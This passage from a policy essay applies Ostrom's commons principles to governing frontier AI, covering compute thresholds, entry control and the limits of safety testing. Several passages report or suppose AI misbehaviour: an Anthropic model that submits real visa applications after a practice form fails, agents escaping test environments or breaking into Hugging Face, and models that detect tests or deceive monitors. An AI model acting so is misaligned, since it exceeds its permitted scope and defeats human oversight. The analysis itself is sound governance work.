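Stern kept the other six principles and reworded three of them, including the one that gives users a say in the rules. He asked why the main users would protect a resource if most of the harm from damaging it would fall on others. His version calls for meaningful participation by "the range of interested and affected parties". For AI, this would give a say to the people exposed to a catastrophe, whether or not they build or use the systems.

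In his version, monitors should be independent of the users and accountable to the same wide range of people. The largest users are best placed to measure their own activity, but they have an incentive to underreport it. Even independent monitors may have to rely on those users for money or information. Monitoring also has to cover the whole world, or harmful activities will move to places that aren't monitored.

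Stern thought that leaving users free to organise was not always the right approach. Households trying to cut their emissions, for example, may also need information and money from higher authorities, while companies that can shift harm onto outsiders may need limits on their freedom. He therefore proposed that higher authorities delegate power as needed and provide knowledge and other resources. He kept graduated sanctions, dispute resolution and nested enterprises on his list unchanged, though he expected penalties and disputes to be difficult to manage when the parties live under different legal systems or in different centuries.

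Stern added four principles:

- Invest in science.
- Combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation.
- Plan for institutions to change.
- Use several types of institution.

Deliberation matters because, when evidence is uncertain, people who profit from a resource are tempted to act as though the most optimistic forecast were correct. They may also control much of the research. Scientists who answer only to the developers would be a particular problem in AI, because frontier developers employ many of the people who study their models' dangers.

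Stern concluded that Ostrom's principles hold up well beyond local commons, with some modification. This seems a little generous, because in Ostrom's successful cases, such as irrigation in Valencia, the people who used the resource governed it, whereas Stern's version has a much wider public overseeing the users. Wider oversight may well be the right response when outsiders bear the costs, but Ostrom's cases are not evidence that it works.

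### Governing when knowledge keeps changing

In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) listed five things institutions must do when a problem is complex and keeps changing: provide trustworthy information, deal with conflict, get people to follow the rules, supply infrastructure and be prepared for change. Infrastructure includes technology that makes rules affordable to enforce. Barbed wire, for example, made private grazing rights cheaper to enforce. A cheap and reliable way to check what a data centre is doing might do the same for some AI rules.

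Canada's northern cod fishery was regulated using bad information. In the 1980s, official estimates suggested that the stock was recovering, so the government set generous catch limits. The estimates relied on offshore catches and treated several distinct cod populations as one. Inshore fishers doubted the figures because they were catching ever-smaller fish, but nobody took their evidence into account. The stock collapsed, and the government banned cod fishing. Engineers who work with AI models every day may similarly notice problems that a few headline test scores miss.

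Dietz and colleagues argued that fixed rules tend to fail because they rely too much on current knowledge. They preferred institutions that can adapt and that guard against unlikely but very harmful outcomes, even if that means giving up some short-term benefits. Both aims are sensible for catastrophic AI risk, but they can conflict. If officials can easily revise a rule when they learn something new, developers can also more easily lobby them to weaken it.

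For larger-scale problems, Dietz and colleagues emphasised structured dialogue among scientists, users and the public, and overlapping layers of institutions. They also recommended mixing markets, government rules and community self-government, because someone who evades one type of rule may still be bound by another. They acknowledged that researchers had tested these ideas less thoroughly at large scales than in local commons.

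Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues (2009), in *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies*, adapted this advice to new technologies for the US Department of Energy, which was interested in using genetic engineering to produce energy. They suggested repeating the dialogue at each stage from research to application, and whenever important new information appeared. They also wanted coordination between developers, who usually know a technology best and may influence one another informally, and governments, which can set limits in the public interest.

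They presented these suggestions as working hypotheses and thought that a theory about people using up resources might need changes to cover newly created hazards. They also pointed out that engineers can estimate the chance of an accident by tracing the paths that lead to it, but that this helps much less when nobody has foreseen the paths. The same difficulty applies to any AI rule that depends on an estimate of risk.

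### Five large systems

In *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014) tested the principles on Indonesia's forests, the River Rhine, Australia's Great Barrier Reef, Atlantic bluefin tuna and the ozone layer. They traced 20 to 40 years of each system's history and judged whether each principle helped explain its successes or failures. The Rhine, the reef and the ozone layer were partial successes. Indonesia kept losing forest, though more slowly for a time after its dictatorship fell in 1998, and bluefin tuna remained far below their historical numbers.

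| Principle | Stern's verdict | Supportive cases out of five (Fleischman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | 5 |
| Rules suited to local conditions | Possibly | 4 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | Not judged separately | 3 |
| Users' say in the rules | Yes, for all affected parties | 2 |
| Monitors present | Yes | 5 |
| Monitors accountable to users | Yes, but to all affected parties | 0 |
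| Graduated sanctions | Yes | 4 |
| Dispute resolution | Yes | 4 |
| Right to organise | Yes, with active help | 1 |
| Nested enterprises | Yes | 2 or 3 |

Stern and Fleischman and colleagues disagree less about boundaries than it seems, because they define them differently. Stern meant that nobody can fence off a global resource. Fleischman and colleagues also counted clear rights and duties as boundaries, such as those set by a treaty that settles who must cut which emissions. Frontier AI could have boundaries of that kind if governments specified which developers have obligations.

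Two of the scores in the table seem too high. Fleischman and colleagues counted four cases as support for graduated sanctions, but they found no specific evidence that gradation had clearly affected the outcome in any of the five. They also found no clear evidence for dispute resolution, and inferred its presence from working courts and successful negotiations. They chose the cases partly because they knew them well, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of so many conditions, so they treated their findings as hypotheses for further research.

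The most surprising result is that several of the large systems improved even though their monitors, mostly government or international agencies, had little accountability to users. Accountable monitors had the strongest support in the earlier review of local cases. A likely reason for the difference is that the users of a village forest suffer if it fails, whereas a factory upstream on the Rhine can escape the harm its pollution does downstream. A monitor who answered to the factory would have good reason to be lenient. Environmental groups, waterworks and Dutch farmers' associations, many of whose members depended on clean water, helped with the monitoring instead. AI developers are in a similar position to the factory, so their inspectors should also answer mainly to people other than the developers.

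The Rhine also shows the advantage of having a few large polluters. Big firms reported their own discharges and faced penalties, and factory pollution fell. Farm pollution proved much harder to reduce, and farmers faced neither monitoring nor penalties. Like the big firms, frontier developers are few and easy to find, but the risk they create is much harder to measure than zinc in wastewater.

Bluefin tuna did badly despite an international commission, a treaty and several layers of government. Member governments bargained every year over quotas on behalf of their own fishing industries and routinely ignored or manipulated scientific advice on how much to catch. Governments that see their AI companies as national champions might bargain over safety rules in the same way.

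### Why the ozone layer was easier to protect

In the 1970s, scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it became the most widely ratified treaty in United Nations history. Before the treaty, concentrations of the main ozone-depleting gases had been rising faster than those of carbon dioxide. Dietz and colleagues reported that this growth slowed by the early 1990s and that the total concentration later appeared to level off. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly because the gases last so long in the atmosphere.

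Fleischman and colleagues describe several advantages besides the cheap substitutes that Anomaly pointed to. Large companies helped make the rules, and the chemical manufacturer DuPont had a key role in the first negotiations. An agreement to share costs between rich and poor countries broke a stalemate. Scientists agreed about the problem, informed the public and argued for solutions, while campaigning groups pressured governments. The treaty's secretariat monitored compliance, which was high.

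Barrett considered trade sanctions an important reason for the Montreal Protocol's success, but no country has faced them. The threat may have been enough to deter cheating, or countries may have complied because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made compliance cheap. We can't determine which explanation is right from the ozone case alone, so it is weak evidence that similar sanctions would restrain AI developers who had much more to lose by complying.

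Governments could copy some of these advantages for AI by bringing developers into the negotiations and compensating countries that lose from restraint, though a developer that holds back its most capable model may have nothing equally profitable to sell. Knowledge of the cause is harder to copy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists well-identified causes among the conditions under which societies have managed technological risks more effectively, even when the technology is new. The ozone negotiators could name the harmful chemicals and limit the quantity of each. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence which properties would make an AI model catastrophic, so an AI treaty would have to limit rough proxies for the danger, such as the computing power used in training or scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

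## Who counts as a frontier developer, and can entry be controlled?

Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, protects people who limit their use of a resource from outsiders who would take what they have saved. Outsiders can similarly take customers and engineers from an AI developer that holds back, and can also create the danger it was trying to avoid. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom wrote that a group that can choose its members can admit people who accept the rules and turn away those who do not.

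Ostrom and Edella Schlager distinguished five separate rights over a shared resource: to enter, to harvest, to manage how others use the resource, to exclude people, and to sell or lease any of these rights. Schlager found that inshore fishers with the first three could organise themselves, and that those who could also exclude outsiders were better able to protect their fishery and invest in it. AI developers have only the equivalent of the first two. They can build models and sell access to them, but only governments have anything like the power to regulate developers or stop new ones from starting.

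Drawing a boundary is also easier than defending it. Official maps clearly show the edges of Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, but in one farming community in its buffer zone, almost 80% of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. The researchers Morrow and Hull proposed adding a requirement to Ostrom's boundary principle that users be able to defend the resource from outsiders, and Ostrom thought this improved it.

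For AI, the group boundary determines which companies have duties, and the hazard boundary separates models that could cause a catastrophe from those that could not. Nobody knows exactly where the hazard boundary lies, and it may move. That doesn't necessarily rule out applying Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries. African herders use different pastures depending on the season and the rainfall, but Ostrom thought their boundaries were still fairly clear because the herders know who has priority where.

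### The legal definitions

Lawmakers mostly identify frontier developers by how much computation they use in training, measured in arithmetic operations such as a single multiplication. Under Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act* (ai-act-law.eu), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

*California SB 53* (2025) sets the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). Anyone who trains a model above the line is a frontier developer, but only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to publish a frontier safety framework. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors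 but few sales could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework.

New York's definitions first differed from California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, included developers' spending on computation in its definitions and also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced these definitions with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

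| Law | Models covered | Companies with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Any provider of such a model |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| New York, first version | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, or a model distilled from one of these for over $5 million | More than $100 million spent in total on computation for frontier models |
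| New York, final version | Same as California | Same as California |

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the threshold in Europe but below it in California and New York.

All these numbers will need revising. The European Commission can change its threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both are good tests of whether a boundary is clear in Ostrom's sense.

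### Defining the model or the company

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues for using computation to define frontier developers because it is strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. It adds that the largest training runs are so expensive that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators can also see who is preparing a large run by tracking scarce chips and energy, and can roughly predict the resulting model's capabilities. These arguments are weaker when progress comes from something other than larger training runs.

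Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued for defining the company rather than setting a threshold for the computation used to train a model. They pointed to OpenAI's o1, which "thinks" before answering and does better with more time. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The operations are also difficult to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include failed training runs, the computation that produced artificial training data, or customers' use of a model that keeps learning during that use.

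Rules about individual models would not cover some of the dangers a company can create. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous in combination.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Companies change less quickly than models, so lawmakers would have to update this definition less often than one based on models. They also wouldn't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared this approach with banking regulation, where regulators supervise the institution because its products change quickly and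 a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

A third possibility, which seems the most direct, is to define frontier models by their dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this premature because researchers disagree about how to measure those abilities. Such a definition would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring the company under the law.

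Ball and Ramakrishnan considered two objections to their proposal. A developer might divide its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue for the same reason. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose makers spend far less than $1 billion. They admitted they had no very good answer to this.

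Their proposal gives a better boundary for the group, because companies make the decisions, sign the agreements and suffer the penalties, but the hazard still needs its own boundary. Many proposals now combine the two boundaries. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), for example, would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have the regulator review the computation threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

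### How quickly thresholds go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount they need falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the amount needed had halved about every eight months, a little slower than threefold a year. Their 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months.

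| Time for the requirement to halve | Operations needed after two years for what takes 10²⁶ today | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |

The estimate used models from 2012 to 2023, and the current rate may differ. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the link between computation and capability to weaken further if AI systems took over much of the research and found more efficient designs. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold would be badly out of date within a few years.

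More models pass the threshold as computation gets cheaper and training runs grow. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. MLex has reported that France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also support revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest the presumption.

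Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced developers has to rise as their training runs grow. One meant to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon has to fall as such models take less computation to build, so a single threshold cannot do both for long. California's yearly review is meant to keep the law aimed at the frontier, although the legislature acknowledged in the same act that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further laws.

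Computation after initial training makes the proxy less accurate still. When governments first proposed these thresholds, the usual view was that about 99% of a model's training computation went into its initial training. By 2025, according to industry estimates that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, 10% to 20% was used afterwards. California and New York count this later training but not the computation a model uses to answer a question, so a model can become more capable by using more of it without moving closer to the threshold. They also do not add together the training computation of many small models that are used together.

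### Who is in the group?

In December 2026, the strongest public models came from three American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX, were also building advanced models. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier.

The group is larger if it includes developers a few months behind. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. In October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 (The Next Web). Amazon followed in December with Ergo (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). In Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

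If the three leading developers agreed not to build a model with some dangerous ability, they would only delay that ability until a follower reached it, which might take less than a year. Followers might also slow down, since they would have fewer new models to learn from, but nobody knows by how much.

Open weights also blur the line between developers and users. Anyone who downloads a model can change it, including by training away its safeguards, and its maker cannot take it back. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission presumes such a person has become the provider of a new model if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold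 is 10²⁵, so someone who used a hundredth of that to remove the safeguards would normally fall outside the presumption, however dangerous the result.

Developers can enter more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on a frontier model's answers. New York's first definition would have covered some distilled models even when their own training used little computation. The final version has no such clause, so a distilled model can fall below the threshold because another developer did most of the computation.

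### Can governments keep newcomers out?

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but these controls have not kept Chinese developers out of frontier AI. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model on 2,048 H800 chips, which the American chipmaker Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. The United States later restricted the H800 as well.

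DeepSeek's model used 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the model performed about as well as leading closed models. Export controls on chips may still have gained some time, since Chinese developers might be level with the Americans today if they could have bought every chip they wanted. We can't tell how much time, because we can't observe what would have happened without the controls.

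Large data centres are easier to control than individual chips because they use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. A government could require their owners to report very large training runs or to refuse unlicensed ones. This would work better against a developer trying to overtake the leaders than against one trying to reproduce what the leaders did two years ago, because a run that needs a tenth of the computation can use a data centre a tenth of the size.

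Governments can also require permission to release a model, and the United States moved towards this in 2026. In June, President Trump issued an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Participation was officially voluntary. That same month, however, Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive blocking their use by foreign nationals, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI called its restrictions temporary and opposed making them the long-term default.

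In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

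These events show that a government can, within days, stop a leading company from selling a model. They are weaker evidence that it can control entry, because the restrictions only limited who could use finished models. A developer could still train one and use it internally. The restrictions also bound American companies but not the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. And a newcomer cannot plan for rules it has never seen, just as the Guatemalan farmers could not respect a boundary they had never heard of.

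Developers can make entry harder themselves by keeping their weights secret. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. But if one competitor releases its weights openly, newcomers can get a nearly equal starting point. Secrecy also does little against distillation, in which a newcomer trains a model on another model's answers. To prevent that, a developer would have to turn away customers who look suspicious, including some honest ones.

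### Would entry control protect the incumbents?

A closed group of AI companies could use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors, charge high prices and gather political power. Similar capture has happened in commons. Ostrom noted that where a local elite makes the rules, it tends to take most of the benefits and bear little of the burden.

One reply is that the present laws burden incumbents rather than protect them, since the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a high spending threshold would reduce the pressure towards concentration by sparing start-ups. This is a good defence of the present laws, but only because they do not limit entry. Exempting newcomers does nothing to stop them from taking advantage of the incumbents' restraint.

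A better reply is to make entry depend on conduct, so that anyone who accepts the same obligations may join, because a newcomer's conduct matters more than the number of companies. In the earlier example of five developers with independent risks, a sixth that is equally careful raises the total annual risk from 4.9% to 5.9%, while a sixth with a 10% risk raises it to 14.4%. Keeping out the careful newcomer would reduce competition for a fairly small gain in safety.

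Compliance would still take up a larger share of newcomers' budgets. If the required testing cost $5 million a year, it would add 5% to a $100 million training budget but only 0.05% to a $10 billion one. Public funding for the tests could reduce this difference. It would also help if the people deciding on applications had no stake in the existing companies and had to publish their criteria, which the American government had not done by October 2026.

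### Does the small number of developers help?

The group of frontier AI developers is easier to define than Stern's rejection of clear boundaries implies. Legislators have already specified which companies have duties, and an agreement among the leading developers would need only a few signatures. If the danger comes mainly from a race between the most advanced developers, a boundary around those companies covers most of the danger.

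He was closer to the truth about the hazard. An ability that only three companies have today may be available to dozens within a few years, including some in countries that have not joined any agreement. A boundary around the leaders can delay this but probably cannot prevent it. For a world where dangerous abilities have spread that far, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack with AI. Governments would do better to start that work during the delay, while few developers have those abilities.

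## Can rules be learned from experience when failure may be irreversible?

A group that knows who belongs to it still has to find rules that work. Ostrom's second principle, that rules should suit local conditions, had some of the strongest support in the reviews of local commons. Users could often find such rules because they saw the results of what they did. Ostrom's *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* gives the examples of fishers, who notice when the size or species of their catch changes, and irrigators, who can compare their harvests under different ways of sharing water. They might lose part of a harvest to a bad rule, but they could change the rule before the next harvest.

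### Farmers and engineers in Nepal

Ostrom and colleagues used irrigation in Nepal to show how valuable this knowledge can be. They compared 97 farmer-owned systems with 21 government-owned ones by cropping intensity, where 100% means that farmers use all the land for one full season a year and 200% means two. At the head of the canal, where water arrives first, intensity was 246% in the farmers' systems and 208% in the government's. At the tail, it was 237% and 182%. Land at the tail therefore did almost as well as land at the head under the farmers' rules, but clearly worse in the government's systems.

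The government's systems diverted water from the river with modern headworks of concrete and steel, while the farmers built theirs from mud, stone and trees. Yet government ownership and modern headworks were each associated with less water at the tail end of the system, even in an analysis that controlled for the system's size, the slope of the land, differences in farmers' incomes and other sources of water.

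Governments don't choose sites at random, so the comparison may still partly reflect harder locations. That objection applies less to the Chiregad system, which replaced five farmers' systems in the same place. Its designers concentrated on the engineering and did not study the farmers' rules. By 1999, the new system had never reliably supplied more than two of the villages, and farm output was lower than before.

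### Who knows AI as well as farmers know a canal?

For frontier AI, the developers are closest to the farmers' position. They see how training changes a model, and they have records of what it does for its users. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll tested how well outsiders could estimate misbehaviour without those records. They had recent models continue public conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from the WildChat collection, and compared the resulting misbehaviour with misbehaviour in real use. The estimates were fairly good for ordinary conversations. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. Outsiders therefore seem to be worst informed about some of the behaviour that could do great damage.

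Even a developer's knowledge is limited. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a new OpenAI model's behaviour from conversations with its predecessor. They kept the beginning of each conversation, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to look for misbehaviour. In cases where they could compare this method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts and a misbehaviour's frequency had changed substantially, their method correctly predicted whether it had risen or fallen 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

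Predicting how often faults would occur was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. In one fault, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that this would happen 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but it happened 35.2 times. The fault was fairly common and mostly harmless, and the researchers had about 1.3 million conversations to work with.

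The farmers had also seen fields dry out, the failure they wanted to prevent, whereas no developer has seen an AI catastrophe. The models also change much faster than a canal. OpenAI deployed the four models in the study between August 2025 and March 2026, and a rule that suits one model may not suit the next.

### Many experiments at once

Ostrom and colleagues made a further argument for self-government. When many communities set their own rules, each is still as likely to make a mistake, but they are much less likely to all fail at once. Ostrom's example was a coast of inshore fisheries where each policy change has a one-in-ten chance of failing. A single agency's changes would fail along the whole coast one time in ten, while three authorities that choose their rules independently would all fail together only one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Her published text gives 1 in 100, which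 is the figure for two authorities, but the argument holds with either number.

Suppose three fisheries on a coast each try a different rule, and each rule has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. This is tolerable because the other fisheries still have fish and their users can avoid the failed rule. A large enough AI catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever developer caused it, so the low chance of all developers failing at once is little comfort.

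Suppose again that five developers have independent risks. A good rule keeps a developer's risk of catastrophe at 1% a year, a bad rule lets it rise to 10%, and one rule in ten is bad. If all five follow the same rule, the total risk is 4.9% when the rule is good and 41% when it is bad, for an average of 8.5%. If each follows its own rule, a developer's average risk is 1.9%, and the total is 1 − 0.981⁵, or 9.1%. Using different rules therefore doesn't reduce the total risk here. It would help only if developers could recognise the bad rules before a catastrophe and then copy the good ones.

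Ostrom's argument also required the authorities to be "genuinely independent". AI developers train their models on much of the same data and use similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

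Sharing wrong answers is very different from sharing a catastrophe, but there is more direct evidence. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The firms had apparently been making the same mistake at the same time.

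### What years without a catastrophe show

No developer has yet caused an AI catastrophe, but this record is only weak evidence of safety. If each developer-year (one developer's work for one year) carries the same independent chance *p* of catastrophe, the chance of *n* developer-years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence.

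*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents waiting for permission to act unsupervised. After ten clean trials, a failure rate of 25.9% is still possible. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that showing a rate below 1% takes 299 clean trials.

| Yearly rate to rule out | Clean developer-years it takes | Calendar years with five developers |
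|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 29 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599 |

The 26% is the highest yearly rate that the record doesn't exclude, not an estimate of the risk. Someone who began by thinking every rate equally likely would put the chance of catastrophe in the eleventh developer-year at 1 in 12, or 8.3%, while someone with good reasons for optimism would start with a much lower estimate and end with one too. Ten developer-years without a catastrophe do little to settle such disagreements, because they have a 90.4% chance of happening if the yearly rate is 1% and a 95.1% chance if it is 0.5%.

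The real record is weaker evidence than the formula assumes, because developers' risks are connected and their models keep changing. A safe year with a model that could not help anyone design a virus is poor evidence about a model that can. Officials in Castellón, by contrast, dealt with many small water thefts every year, on canals that hardly changed.

### Can tests replace experience of disaster?

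Testers can run far more trials than there will ever be developer-years. Kaur points out that AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to show that a model gives harmful replies less than 1% of the time. A test that finds no harmful replies is therefore evidence about common harms, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. If one model gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of such prompts and another to 0.05%, the worse model is still 77% as likely as the better one to get through all 520 without a harmful reply.

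Rare failures matter because people use these models so much. Williams and colleagues accept that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably not reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%. If people then had a billion conversations with the model, the failure would happen about 100 times.

Researchers have found ways to estimate the risk of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, which misbehaves more often, and then reducing the weight of each harmful reply to reflect how much less likely the original model is to produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to much larger numbers of queries. Skilled attackers can also provide strong evidence. In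 Kaur's example, an attack succeeds against unsafe models 90% of the time and against safe ones 10% of the time. One failed attack then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean replies to ordinary prompts when testing for a harm with a 0.1% rate. But this comparison requires knowing both success rates, which is difficult for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

The first two methods also require testers to know which failure they are looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that partly avoids this requirement. Testers keep drawing inputs at random and recording each new kind of failure, and stop once the estimated chance of finding another new kind is low enough. The guarantee covers inputs like those in the test, so it may not hold if people start using the model for something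 new, or if models detect tests and behave differently in them.

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can draw on more than the number of trials without a failure. For instance, if a model cannot plan a simple laboratory procedure, its developer can reasonably argue that it will not help anyone make a biological weapon. This kind of argument seems the best substitute for experience, but it gets harder to make as models improve. A safety case must also cover every important route to disaster, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) warns that analysts have not anticipated many of the catastrophic risks of frontier AI.

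### When is a near miss informative?

There are many near misses. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The number alone is a poor measure of the chance of catastrophe, because most incidents may stop at the first safeguard.

Suppose that 1,000 agents escape from their test environments in a year, that ten of them reach a system where they could do enormous harm, and that a final safeguard stops all ten. The record gives a good estimate of how often an escape gets that far, about 1%. But it contains only ten trials of the final safeguard, and ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% per attempt. Another 10,000 escapes that never reached such a system would add no evidence about the safeguard. The most informative near misses are those that come closest to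 catastrophe, provided investigators can find out what stopped them.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. This is good evidence that a model may move from a test to a real system when it meets an obstacle, and this could happen with a more dangerous system. It was lucky that the form was for a visa. The case gives no evidence about whether a model would help someone with a biological weapon.

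Near misses can also make a set of safeguards look stronger than it is. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But the failures may not be independent, because a model that can deceive its human reviewers may also deceive the automated monitors. If one such weakness defeats all three safeguards once in 1,000 times, they fail together a thousand times more often, and incidents in which only one safeguard failed would not reveal that weakness.

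Someone also has to report the near misses. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. The law does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. In October 2026, the White House demanded immediate disclosure of incidents involving developers' models, but Hoefer reported that officials still had to design the process.

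*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends copying two features of aviation's system for learning from mistakes. Aviation uses independent investigators, and it separates reporting from legal liability so that people can admit an error without being punished. Aviation authorities accept that some accidents will happen and work hard to learn from each one. AI regulators could take the same approach to mistakes on visa forms, but not to a disaster that might kill millions of people.

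### Rules for a disaster nobody has seen

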